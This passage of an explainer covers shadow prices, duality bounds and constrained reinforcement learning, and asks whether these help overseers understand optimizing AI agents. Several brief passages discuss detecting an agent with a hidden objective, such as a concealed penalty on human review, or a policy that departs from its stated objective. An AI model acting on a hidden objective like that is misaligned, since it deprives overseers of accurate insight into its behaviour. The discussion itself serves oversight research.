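The left side is the plan's score. With 10 hours, the right side is 10, which proves that doing only P is best and closes the gap of 4.8 points. The same formula gives 10 for 9 hours and 16 for 11, the correct answers to both what-if questions. Ordinary prices can't do this because they have no rounding step.

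The formula explains the choice well because it shows that the agent needs 11 hours before a second project is possible. But it isn't exact for every number of hours. With 5 hours, it gives a cap of 10 points, while the best score is 6. A price function that was always exact would have to contain the answer to every version of the problem. In larger problems, even a function that is exact for one version may take many rounds of combining and rounding to build, and then it is no easier to understand than the solver's own calculation.

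### Reading bounds from a search tree

Solvers usually handle yes-or-no decisions by branch and bound. They solve the relaxed problem, pick a decision that came out as a fraction, and split the problem into a no branch and a yes branch. They repeat this within each branch until they rule it out or find its best plan. For P and Q, the relaxed solution includes four-fifths of Q, so the solver splits on Q. The best plan without Q is P, for 10 points, but the solver has to split the branch with Q again on P. The search ends with three groups of plans, called leaves: those without Q, those with Q but not P, and those with both.

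Each leaf has its own relaxed problem and therefore its own prices. These prices remain useful after the data change because the three leaves still cover every possible plan, so the highest of their bounds is still a valid cap on the best score. Schrage and Wolsey used this idea in 1985 for changes to limits, and Deza and colleagues extend it to changes in any of the numbers.

When a leaf has no feasible plan, a bound can still be found by replacing the limit on hours with a penalty per hour, as in the Lagrangian. Any penalty gives a valid bound. Deza and colleagues choose the smallest penalty that keeps the leaf's bound well below the best score in the original problem. In their experiments, the gap is half of that score. For example, doing both projects earns 16 points but takes 11 hours, and only 10 are available. The best score within 10 hours is 10 points, so the leaf's bound must be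 at most 5. The leaf is one hour over the limit, so the penalty is 11 points per hour.

| Hours | Best score | Bound without Q | Bound with Q only | Bound with both | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 6 | −6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 11 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 27 |

The tree gives the exact score for 9, 10 and 11 hours without a new search. At 12 hours, it gives a bound of 27, but the relaxed problem at the top of the tree gives a tighter one, 14.8 + 2 × 1.2 = 17.2. The method therefore works upward from the leaves and, at each split, keeps the tighter of the bound from the branches and the bound from the problem before the split.

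The row for 10 hours is also an optimality certificate. An overseer can check that the leaves cover every plan and that no leaf's bound exceeds 10. But such certificates can be long. The trees averaged more than 500,000 nodes for the largest problems that Deza and colleagues tested.

Their main theorem says how quickly a bound based on old prices can deteriorate in a linear program. The difference between this bound and the true best score is at most

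*κC* × (change in limits) + 2*M* × (change in objective) + 2*MκC* × (change in resource use).

Each change is the sum of the absolute changes in the numbers concerned. *C* is the sum of the absolute values of the original objective's coefficients, *M* is the largest absolute value any variable can have, and *κ* is a constant that depends on how the constraints fit together. Halving all the changes therefore halves the guaranteed bound on the error. Deza and colleagues prove that none of the three coefficients could be smaller.

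If resource use changes, the theorem also requires a plan with enough slack in every constraint to absorb the change. Without this condition, a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose the agent wants to maximize *x*, up to 1, under the rule 0 × *x* ≤ 0, which always holds. If the 0 in front of *x* becomes any positive number, however small, the best score falls from 1 to 0, but the old prices would still give a bound of 1.

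The theorem covers the linear problem at each leaf but not the whole problem with its yes-or-no decisions. The bound from the tree is always valid, but its distance from the true score has to be found by experiment. Deza and colleagues tested the bound on four kinds of problem: choosing compatible items in a network, picking winning bids in an auction, deciding where to open facilities, and scheduling power plants. For each of 60 solved problems, they changed single numbers, mostly by 1%, 5% or 10%, and chose changes that could make the original plan worse than another.

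For every type of change to the objective, the average gap between the bound and the true best value was at most 0.35%. The bounds were weakest for changes in electricity demand, with average gaps of up to 2.07% and some individual gaps above 10%. Each answer took less than a millisecond on a GPU. Gurobi, running on an ordinary processor, took between 2,000 and 240,000 times as long in total to reach equally strong bounds. Microsoft's OptiGuide answers planners' what-if questions about the company's cloud supply chain by solving the model again each time, so a method like this could save a lot of time.

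A bound limits how much a change could have improved the score, but it doesn't show an overseer what the agent would have done. The tree can partly show that if someone supplies a good plan for the changed problem. If the bound on all plans that open a certain facility is worse than the supplied plan's score, no best plan opens that facility. With the true best score as the comparison, the quickest version of this test settled about 62% of the yes-or-no decisions in the facility problems, but only 10% in the power-plant problems when demand changed.

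Before the method can answer any questions, it needs the search tree from a plain branch-and-bound solve of the original problem, and building that tree takes the most computation. The search can't rely on the shortcuts that commercial solvers use to simplify a problem beforehand or cut off fractional solutions, because those shortcuts may not be valid after the data change. With a limit of 12 hours per problem, the researchers' own solver finished 921 of 1,000 auction problems but only 113 of 1,000 network problems. They could test the method only on problems the solver had finished.

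## Do these explanations help the people who oversee the agent?

A correct explanation helps overseers only if they can understand and use it. Someone who knows no linear programming will get little from a printout showing a shadow price of 6.67, so researchers have long tried to build software that puts such numbers into words.

### From prices to sentences

An early attempt was ANALYZE, Harvey Greenberg's program for helping people interpret solved linear programs. In his four-part series *How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* (1993 and 1994), he wanted to show beginners useful ways of looking at results and to write down an expert's reasoning precisely enough for a program to follow it. *The ANALYZE rulebase for supporting LP analysis* (1996) explains how to design the rules and says that people ask why a value is what it is more often than they ask what would happen if something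 changed.

The second article of *How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* applies this "why" question to prices. One way to answer it is path tracing, which follows a price back through the plan to the costs that account for it.

Suppose a company needs 150 tons of boards in a city. Each ton of boards takes 2 tons of logs, $12 of sawing and $8 of shipping. One forest sells logs for $16 a ton but has only 200 tons, and a second has plenty at $20. The cheapest plan buys 200 tons of logs from the first forest and 100 from the second. A ton of boards costs $54.67 on average, but the shadow price, the cost of supplying one more ton, is $60. Every activity in use breaks even at the shadow prices, so a program can work backward from the $60:

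1. Shipping costs $8, so a ton of boards at the sawmill is worth $52.
2. Sawing costs $12 and uses 2 tons of logs, so a ton of logs is worth $20.
3. The second forest sells logs for $20 and has more to sell, so the trail ends at an actual cost.

Tracing the $20 back to the first forest instead would split it into a $16 cost and a $4 shadow price for that forest's limited supply, and that shadow price would itself need explaining.

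ANALYZE did the algebra and then used the names in the model to put the result into English. For the boards, a suitable sentence would be, "One more ton would cost $60, because the company would have to buy 2 tons of logs from the second forest for $40 and spend $20 on sawing and shipping."

Some shadow prices can't be traced this way. In the two-task problem, the shadow prices of a GPU-hour and a review hour depend on each other because both tasks use both resources. The overseer has to solve for the two together or settle for an explanation in terms of swapping one task for the other.

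A rule can also produce a clear sentence from an unreliable price. If the first forest had exactly 300 tons of logs, one more ton of boards would still cost $60, but one fewer would save only $52. A solver could report either figure, and the rule's explanation would be based on that figure.

### What developers use in practice

For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who develop optimization models in fields such as health care, logistics and defense. The interviews lasted 44 minutes on average. Each participant described one or two real projects and drew a diagram of the work, from the client's first request to the finished system.

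To check a model, the developers mostly looked at the plans it produced. They used common sense (what the researchers call "sniff tests"), tried small cases, drew charts, and showed draft plans to the people who would use them. The paper reports that only two of the 15 used sensitivity analysis or extra metrics. One developer estimated that 99% of the time, the customer turned out to have a requirement that the model lacked. Shadow prices can't reveal a missing requirement because they are calculated from the model as it stands. A person who has to work a roster may spot the omission right away, as the head nurses in Yamanashi did.

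This is weak evidence about shadow prices, since the interviewers asked about whole projects and a developer might use shadow prices without mentioning them. All the participants were developers rather than overseers, and six were doctoral students. Still, developers should find shadow prices easier to understand than most people do, so others probably don't rely on them more. The participants did want tools that quickly show how changing one quantity affects another, as sensitivity analysis does.

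### Do people make better decisions?

Interviews can't show whether an explanation improves anyone's judgment. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) call the usefulness of explanations "insufficiently validated" because researchers often test one format at a time without examining how different kinds of users respond. They want studies to measure what users do, such as how long they take to decide and what they revise, as well as what they report. Asking people whether they trust an explanation isn't enough, since they may trust it too much when it agrees with what they already believe.

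The closest positive result comes from case studies of TalkToModel, a dialogue system for asking questions about machine-learning models. Chen and colleagues cite these studies as showing that the system significantly improved healthcare workers' understanding of a model that predicts disease. That model doesn't choose plans, so the benefit may not carry over to an optimizing agent.

Researchers could easily test whether the explanations help. They could show overseers the two-task plan, give half of them the sensitivity analysis, and ask how much of task A the agent would do with 110 review hours instead of 80. The correct answer is 30 units, down from 40, but many people would probably expect an increase because A needs review. Researchers could also mix in plans from an agent with a hidden penalty for human review and count how often each group noticed the penalty. Both parts of the test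 have right answers, so the result wouldn't depend on whether people liked the explanations.

### The nurse and the auditor

Aydın and colleagues argue that shadow prices are tools for modellers and mean little to a nurse who questions her shift or a patient whose surgery is late. They call for a field of explainable optimization that starts from what each person needs to know, and distinguish four roles. The table gives typical questions for each role and adds an analysis that could answer them.

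| Role | For example | Typical question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The designer or organization | Does the model capture how we work? | Shadow prices, ranges and test cases |
| Operator | A dispatcher | Will this route fail if traffic rises by 15%? | A new solution with the changed data |
| Affected party | A patient | What would change the date of my surgery? | A counterfactual explanation |
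| Oversight body | A regulator or auditor | Did the plan respect the fairness rules? | A check of the plan against the written rules |

The nurse's roster consists of yes-or-no decisions, so there may be no valid shadow prices for even an expert in duality to use. She could use a contrastive answer, for example that the only colleague who could take her Saturday night shift would then get too little rest before Sunday.

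The oversight body's staff are professionals who can, for the most part, learn to read shadow prices. Monitoring Analytics already does such work for PJM's electricity market, and checking an optimality certificate takes only multiplication and addition. An auditor may even prefer a certificate to a plain-language summary, because the certificate can be checked.

But even trained overseers can't answer every question from prices. An optimality certificate, for instance, won't show whether 40 points was a reasonable value for task A. Aydın and colleagues stress that people also need to know whether the trade-offs behind a plan are legitimate. The people affected by a plan often have the relevant information, so an auditor who never talks to the nurses will miss some of the problems with a roster.

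Counterfactual explanations can also be unhelpful. Aydın and colleagues give the example of telling job applicants they would have been hired if they had been younger, which gives them nothing to act on. They add that finding a workable change by trial and error can make frustrated users angrier.

They also propose choosing plans that are easier to explain, for instance by limiting the number of segments in a driver's route. Such rules can lower the score, as requiring equal amounts of A and B did in the two-task problem.

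### Asking a solver questions in plain English

A language model can let each of these people ask questions in their own words. In the systems below, a solver chooses the plan and the language model only helps explain it, which is a different task from reporting its own objectives.

Chen and colleagues' system, OptiChat, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the code of the optimization model and describes each part in plain English. This helps the system connect a phrase such as "output limits" with the right numbers.
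2. When a user asks a question, a language model sorts it by type.
3. For most types, the language model then selects a ready-made function, such as one that looks up dual variables. For "why not" questions, it writes code that adds the user's alternative as a constraint.
4. The solver does any new calculation that is needed, and a language model puts the result into words.

The researchers tested OptiChat on 24 optimization models with 172 questions that 29 people with optimization experience wrote and answered. With OpenAI's o3, the best of the four language models tested, OptiChat got 88.9% of the questions right. Its accuracy ranged from 97.4% for looking up data to 78.4% for "why not" questions. When the researchers removed the ready-made functions, so that o3 had to write all the code, accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero. Newer language models would probably do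 better, but a tested function is still a safer way to get a price than code written on the spot.

For every type except "why not", an answer counted as correct if the system had picked the right function and inputs. The researchers saw no invented results in the wording of the answers, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether users understood them. In one sample conversation, a user asks how profit would change if production capacity changed. The reply says that more overtime capacity at one facility would increase profit by "an impressive 191.20 units". It doesn't mention that this is the gain per unit of capacity, or how much capacity the company could add before the gain shrank. A manager who planned to add 100 units couldn't tell whether to expect a gain of 19,120 or far less.

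In another conversation, the solver found that a company couldn't manage with one recycling center. The reply's explanation, that a single center "might not have sufficient capacity", was a guess. A minimal conflicting set would have identified the actual reason.

### Explaining with conflicts instead of prices

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* presents LLMxMIP, a method that turns the user's question into a constraint and adds the requirement that the new plan score at least as well as the original. The solver then finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The method links constraints that involve the same decisions, labels each with an English phrase, and gives the resulting graph to a language model to write up. It doesn't use prices, because the researchers consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations.

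In one example, a student asks why a six-semester degree plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The courses that build on it run only in spring, so the student couldn't take them until semester 6. One of them must come before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn, and the plan has no autumn semester after semester 6.

Semester 3 would have been just as good as the semester in the plan, and the method correctly finds no conflict. A language model given only the plan and the course data answered as if the question's premise were true, giving a prerequisite problem as the reason.

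In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote explanations from either the graph or a plain list of the same constraints. Explanations written from the graph mentioned 84% of the relevant constraints for degree plans and 85% for project schedules, compared with 64% and 69% for those written from the list. This is a clear improvement, but the omissions matter because the constraints in a minimal set conflict only when all of them are present, so a reader missing even one could not confirm that the request was impossible.

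The degree-plan explanations were also hard to read. A standard readability formula estimated that readers would need about 21 years of education to follow them, with either prompt, although they were meant for undergraduates. Long course names probably account for some of the high estimate. The researchers plan to test the explanations on students.

### Testing for misread prices

*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can interpret dual variables correctly. In its benchmark of 100 optimization problems, the systems must build a model, revise one, or explain a solution. For some explanation questions, they are given a constraint's slack and its dual variable from the relaxed problem, and must say what one unit more or less would do.

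The researchers first wrote these as multiple-choice questions with three kinds of wrong answer, then made them open-ended. Projects P and Q from the previous section illustrate the mistakes. With 10 hours available, the agent does only P and leaves 4 hours unused. In the relaxed problem, the marginal value of time is 1.2 points per hour.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the whole-number decisions or the price's range | "One more hour adds 1.2 points." (It adds 6.) |
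| Misusing a technical term | "By complementary slackness, the idle hours show that time is not an obstacle." |
| Reversing the sign or the direction | "One more hour lowers the score by 1.2 points." |

Of the 20 language models tested, GPT-5.4 explained best, with 86.5 points out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst, with 13.8. Newer models have since replaced many of them. The scores combine all the explanation questions, so they don't show how often a model misread a price. Skill at building models was only weakly related to skill at explaining them (the correlation was 0.16), so an overseer shouldn't assume that a system that builds good models will explain them well.

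### When to leave a number out

An explanation like "One more hour adds 1.2 points" is dangerous because it is easy to understand. An overseer who saw only 1.2 in a table might ask where it came from, but a fluent sentence gives them less reason to check.

One remedy is to report a shadow price only when the software can justify it. For models with whole-number decisions, OptiChat replies that it can't provide sensitivity analysis and suggests that the user name a specific change, which it can evaluate by solving the model again. Chen and colleagues don't describe a similar exception for degeneracy, although it can make a shadow price wrong for changes in one direction.

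A stricter interface would also check the direction and range of every price. For the examples used so far, it could produce these sentences:

- For the two-task problem: "Each extra review hour adds 6.67 points, up to a total of 200 hours."
- With the cap of 60 units of work: "An extra review hour adds nothing, but losing one would cost 6.67 points."
- For projects P and Q: "With one more hour, the agent would do both projects and score 16 points instead of 10."

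These are as easy to read as the wrong versions but take more computation. The increase is small for a linear program but may be large for a hospital roster. If the software can't finish the calculation, it should give that as the reason for the missing figure.

The wording of a language model's explanations also needs checking, because the model can add a guess or an adjective, whereas ANALYZE's rules gave its explanations a fixed form. Software can compare the figures in a reply with the solver's output, but the reasons given in the reply are harder to check. Showing the solver's results next to the reply would at least let the overseer see which claims a calculation supports.

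Checking shadow prices will not reveal that a model represents the wrong problem. One developer whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed worried that people without optimization expertise would get wrong answers and not know it. Zhou and colleagues found such an error when they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to model a plan for training fighter pilots. The correct answer was 125 pilots. Gemini's program ran without errors and the solver reported an optimal value of 25, but the program had maximized the number of combat jets instead of pilots.

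## Do shadow prices exist for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

The problem that reinforcement learning is meant to solve has shadow prices, because it can be rewritten as a linear program, but an overseer can't read them from the weights of a trained neural network. The prices can show where a policy loses reward, but they reveal much less about why the trained network acts as it does.

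### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a problem in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

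Suppose an agent maintains a program whose code is either clean or messy.

| State | Action | Points | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Work carefully | 5 | Clean |
| Clean | Rush | 8 | Messy |
| Messy | Carry on | 4 | Messy |
| Messy | Tidy up | 0 | Clean |

The code starts clean, and each point counts for 10% less with every step the agent waits for it. The value of a state is the largest discounted total that any policy can earn from there. Working carefully forever earns 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 50 points, which is the value of clean code. Messy code is worth 45, because the agent does best by tidying up, which earns no points and makes the code clean one step later.

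A policy's score isn't linear in its action probabilities. For example, one policy works carefully, would tidy up any mess, and earns 50 points. Another rushes once, makes a mess, and carries on in it forever, earning 44. A policy that picks between their actions with equal probability in every state earns 44.75 points, which is less than the 47-point average of their scores.

The score becomes linear if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy that rushes once has 1 visit with a rush and 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9 visits in which it carries on, so it earns 8 + 9 × 4 = 44 points. Writing *w*, *r*, *c* and *t* for the visits in which the agent works carefully, rushes, carries on and tidies up, the problem is to

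maximize 5*w* + 8*r* + 4*c*

subject to

*w* + *r* = 1 + 0.9(*w* + *t*) (clean)

*c* + *t* = 0.9(*r* + *c*) (messy)

*w*, *r*, *c*, *t* ≥ 0.

Each equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Guo and Laurière (2026) prove in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* that, when the number of steps is fixed, policies correspond to solutions of such a program with the same scores. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the visits in which the agent takes that action there, divided by all visits to the state.

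### The value of a state is a price

The dual of this program looks for the lowest cap on every policy's score, as in any linear program. It has one dual variable per state:

minimize *v*(clean)

subject to

*v*(clean) ≥ 5 + 0.9*v*(clean) (work carefully)

*v*(clean) ≥ 8 + 0.9*v*(messy) (rush)

*v*(messy) ≥ 4 + 0.9*v*(messy) (carry on)

*v*(messy) ≥ 0.9*v*(clean) (tidy up)

The state values, 50 and 45, solve it. They are shadow prices in the usual sense, since one more start with messy code would add 45 points. They are also an optimality certificate. Rougher numbers that satisfy the four inequalities, such as 52 and 47, still give a valid upper bound, here 52 points.

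An action's reduced cost is how much less it is worth than the best action in the same state. Rushing earns 8 points and leaves messy code, worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 after one step of discounting. The total is 48.5, which is 1.5 less than the value of clean code. Carrying on has a reduced cost of 0.5, and careful work and tidying up have none. An overseer who looked only at immediate points would have chosen rushing over careful work, and carrying on over tidying up.

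The earlier breakdown of a worse plan's lost points carries over, with visits in place of units of work:

best score − policy's score = sum of visits × shortfall over all states and actions.

This follows from adding up the shortfalls along a run. Each shortfall subtracts the discounted value of the next state, and the next shortfall adds it back, so only the value of the starting state and the rewards remain. Guo and Laurière prove the identity for a fixed number of steps, and the same cancellation works with discounting.

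| Policy | Score | Loss | From rushing | From carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work carefully | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rush, tidy up, repeat | 42.11 | 7.89 | 7.89 | 0 |
| Rush once, then carry on | 44 | 6 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

### Finding where a policy departs from its stated objective

Using the identity, an overseer can calculate the values from the stated rewards, log how often the agent takes each action in each state, and rank the state-action pairs by visits times shortfall. For the agent that rushes once, carrying on ranks first. A single rush has three times the shortfall of a single step of carrying on, but the agent carries on far more often.

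The list shows where the policy departs from the stated objective but not why. A failure to tidy up, for example, could result from poor training or a hidden objective. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse optimization, starts from the question of which objective would explain the behavior.

The overseer has to use the true value of every state, not just any solution of the dual. Because the best policy never leads to messy code, *v*(messy) can be anything from 45 to 46.67 without changing the cap of 50. If the overseer uses 46, the agent that keeps rushing and tidying up still loses 7.89 points, but the overseer attributes only 3.16 of them to rushing and the other 4.74 to tidying up, even though tidying up is the right thing to do with messy code.

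A loss of zero also doesn't show how the agent would act in states it doesn't visit. An agent that always works carefully, but would carry on if it found a mess, has a loss of zero until a colleague hands it messy code.

In large problems nobody can calculate the values exactly, so the overseer has to learn them from samples. Any errors will look like shortfalls or hide real ones. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign that it has done so. Checking a certificate would reveal this, but it requires testing an inequality for every action in every state, which is infeasible when the states are all the texts a language model might read.

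### A limit on risk

Suppose a different agent repeatedly chooses between a fast action, which earns 10 points with a 0.3 risk of damage, and a slow one, which earns 4 points with no risk. Its average risk may not exceed 0.1.

If the agent is fast a fraction *p* of the time, it earns 4 + 6*p* points on average and its risk is 0.3*p*. With risk limited to 0.1, it does best by being fast one third of the time, which earns 6 points on average. Raising the limit by 0.01 would add 0.2 points, so the shadow price is 20 points per unit of risk.

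As before, we can replace the limit with a charge:

| Price of risk | Fast, after the charge | Slow | Best choice | Average risk | Cap on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | Always fast | 0.3 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | 0 to 0.3 | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | Always slow | 0 | 7 |

The cap is the better action's score after the charge, plus the price times the permitted risk of 0.1. The lowest cap is 6, which the best policy reaches, so there is no duality gap. Without randomizing, the agent would always have to choose the slow action, and there would be a gap of 2 points, much like the gap for projects that an agent must do completely or not at all.

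When a policy is subject to limits, its loss also includes the amount of each limit it leaves unused, multiplied by that limit's shadow price. For example, an agent that is always slow earns 2 points less than the best policy. At a price of 20 per unit of risk, neither action is worse than the other, so the whole loss comes from the 0.1 units of allowed risk that the agent leaves unused (0.1 × 20 = 2).

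### Why there is no duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The result is surprising because the problem isn't convex in the policy.

The proof mixes the best policies for two different limits by tossing a coin at the start of each run to decide which to follow. The expected score and risk are then the averages of the two policies' scores and risks. A single policy can achieve the same result without the initial coin toss, because some policy has exactly the averaged occupancy measure. For the coding agent, averaging the visits of the 50-point and 44-point policies gives 5 visits with careful work, 0.5 with a rush and 4.5 with carrying on. A policy that rushes one time in eleven when the code is clean,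 and always carries on when it is messy, produces those visits and earns 47 points.

The graph of the best score against the limit is therefore concave, for the same reason as in a linear program. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, concavity guarantees that the lowest cap equals the best score.

The argument depends on the limits applying to averages. An agent could satisfy the risk limit by being fast throughout a third of its runs and slow in the rest, which an overseer may not consider safe.

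It also requires a team of agents to share the coin. When team members choose independently, room to spare doesn't always guarantee a zero gap, although Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) assume it does when they extend the approach to such teams in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two agents earn 10 points with risk 0.3 if both are fast, 4 points with no risk if both are slow, and nothing with risk 0.3 if they differ. Within the risk limit of 0.1, they can average 6 points with a shared coin, but with separate coins they can do no better than the 4 points they earn by always being slow.

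### What changes with a neural network

A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that it can come within *ε* of any policy, where *ε* is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error in the lowest cap by

(*B*₀ + *ΛB*) × *ε*/(1 − *γ*).

Here *γ* is the discount factor (0.9 for the coding agent), *B*₀ and *B* are the largest sizes of the main reward and of the limited quantities, and *Λ* is the sum of the multipliers for slightly tighter limits. The error can therefore be larger when these multipliers are large or when the agent has to look far ahead.

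This formula is correct for rewards averaged per step. The paper applies it to discounted totals, which require dividing by 1 − *γ* a second time, because a small chance of a wrong action at each step can leave the agent in a bad state for the rest of the run. The error still goes to zero as *ε* does, so the main conclusion holds. But *ε* may not be small in practice. Paternain and colleagues note that the networks in use mostly output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't closely approximate every policy.

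Their experiment shows both sources of error. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The bridge on the shorter route was unsafe, and the agent had to avoid it with 99% probability. When an exact route-finding algorithm chose the best policy at each price, the duality gap practically vanished. When the agent instead took one small learning step at each price, the gap shrank more slowly and only got close to zero. Treating groups of neighboring squares as a single state widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful policy.

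### At the right price, the agent is indifferent

As in the two-task problem, the price alone doesn't determine the choice. At a price of 20, always being fast is as good as the correct mixture.

This causes trouble in training. Primal-dual training, a common method, raises the shadow price when the agent exceeds a limit and lowers it when the agent is under the limit. Suppose the price is 19.5 and changes after each round by 10 times the gap between the agent's risk and the limit. The agent's best response is to be fast, which exceeds the limit by 0.2 and raises the price to 21.5. It is then slow for two rounds, and the price falls to 20.5 and back to 19.5. Over the three rounds the agent is fast a third of the time, as the best policy requires, but it doesn't follow that policy in any single round. If engineers stopped the training, they would have an agent that takes either three times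 the permitted risk or none.

The 2019 paper describes such methods as converging to the optimal solution, but its theorem is about the cap on the score, not the policy. The same four researchers illustrate the difference in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. With a price of 1 on each requirement, every policy scores the same. At other prices, the agent does best by always staying in one region or by returning to the base as often as it can, and neither policy is guaranteed to meet both requirements. So no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out the right behavior.

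Such ties are probably common. An agent without limits always has a best policy that is deterministic, but limits often force the best policy to randomize. When the best policy randomizes, the agent must be indifferent between at least two policies at the correct price.

The policy can also lag behind the price. After about 382,000 rounds in one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' primal-dual runs, a price crossed the point at which the agent should have changed its behavior, but the agent changed only after about 390,000 rounds. An overseer who read the price from the training log in between would have predicted the wrong behavior.

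Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent works. In the long run the agent then meets every limit and comes close to the best score. The multiplier records how much risk the agent has taken, and it directly affects what the agent does. An overseer could correctly explain a fast action by saying that the agent had recently taken less risk than allowed, so the price had fallen below 20.

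The agents that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues train also use a multiplier while running. A network separately predicts each action's reward and its score on a constraint, which in their tests is to avoid collisions. In their illustration, one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a constraint score of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The agent prefers the second once the multiplier exceeds 0.25. An overseer can find these switching points by varying the multiplier, without retraining the agent. But the constraint predictions are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that the agent will ignore the constraint after its next action.

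### The training problem and the trained agent

Most training methods don't give the finished agent its multiplier, so the shadow price of 20 describes the training problem rather than the agent. If the risk limit rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the optimal policy would be to act fast two times in three. But an agent that had already learned to act fast one time in three would keep doing so unless it was retrained, because the limit isn't one of its inputs.

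The multiplier also doesn't show what the agent has learned to avoid. If the risky machines in training all happened to be red, an agent that avoids red machines and an agent that avoids risk could have the same multiplier in their training logs, but they would behave differently at a risky blue machine.

### Trading helpfulness for safety in a language model

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Constrained alignment adds limits, for example by maximizing helpfulness while requiring a specified gain in safety.

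The objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty removes the ties. With a safety multiplier *λ* and a penalty weight *β*, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × exp((helpfulness + *λ* × safety)/*β*).

Each price has only one such policy. In the fast-and-slow problem, if the original agent were fast half the time and the penalty had a weight of 1, the price would be 22.3 instead of 20, and the only best policy at that price would be to act fast one time in three.

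Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this formula to find the multiplier first and then train the model once. But the formula covers all possible response distributions, including ones a real network can't produce. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, instead alternate between training the model and correcting the multiplier. They prove that the duality gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error. Their bound on how far the trained model's scores are from the best ones shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that error.

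They tested both methods on a model with 7 billion parameters, using one scoring model for helpfulness and another for safety. All figures are gains over the original model.

| Safety gain required | Safety gain, repeated correction | Helpfulness gain, repeated correction | Safety gain, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 9.27 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 9.27 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 9.77 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 8.85 | 5.23 |
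| 7 | 7.14 | 8.63 | 6.50 |
| 8 | 8.73 | 7.04 | 9.29 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 6.88 | 9.57 |

Repeated correction came closer to most of the requirements, but it missed the requirement of 4. The multiplier in these experiments is an exchange rate between the two models' scores, estimated from 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' plot, the estimates lie roughly between 0.2 and 1.2 points of helpfulness per point of safety.

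The results are too uneven to confirm such a rate. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 points per extra point of safety as the safety requirement rose from 6 to 7, by 1.00 from 7 to 8, and by only 0.06 from 8 to 9. If the models were truly optimal, this loss per point could not shrink as the requirement rose. The penalty for moving away from the original model, which these figures leave out, may explain part of the irregularity. Measurement error and incomplete training probably explain some of the rest.

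Comparing trained models can still reveal large differences in shadow prices without relying on the multipliers. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues required gains in both harmlessness and humor. Of two models with nearly the same humor, the one that gained 0.44 points more in harmlessness was 0.39 points less helpful. Of two with nearly the same harmlessness, the one that gained 0.39 points more in humor was only 0.04 points less helpful, which is within the margin of error. Harmlessness clearly had the higher shadow price.

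Researchers are also trying to make the last policy of a training run a good one, so that engineers can stop there. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes "optimistic" updates, which damp swings in the policy and the multiplier by anticipating the next change. If the method works as intended, the final multiplier will at least correspond to the final model.

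### A price for one more search step

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses multipliers to control the resources a question-answering system uses. Three cooperating agents collect facts from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and pass a selection to a language model, which writes the answer. Separate budgets limit changes to the system's working set of facts, search steps, and the amount of text passed to the language model. At the optimum, each multiplier would equal the accuracy gained from one more unit of its budget.

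The trained system wasn't at the optimum. In a test with tight budgets, it stayed within them only 34% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a version without multipliers. It used an average of 0.738 search steps against a budget of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues report a learned multiplier of 0.004, which is larger than a rival method's, and they take the difference as a sign of stronger learning. But the training rule raises a multiplier for as long as the system is over budget, so the multiplier for search steps would still have been rising. An overseer who read 0.004 as evidence that extra budget would hardly improve accuracy could therefore be wrong.

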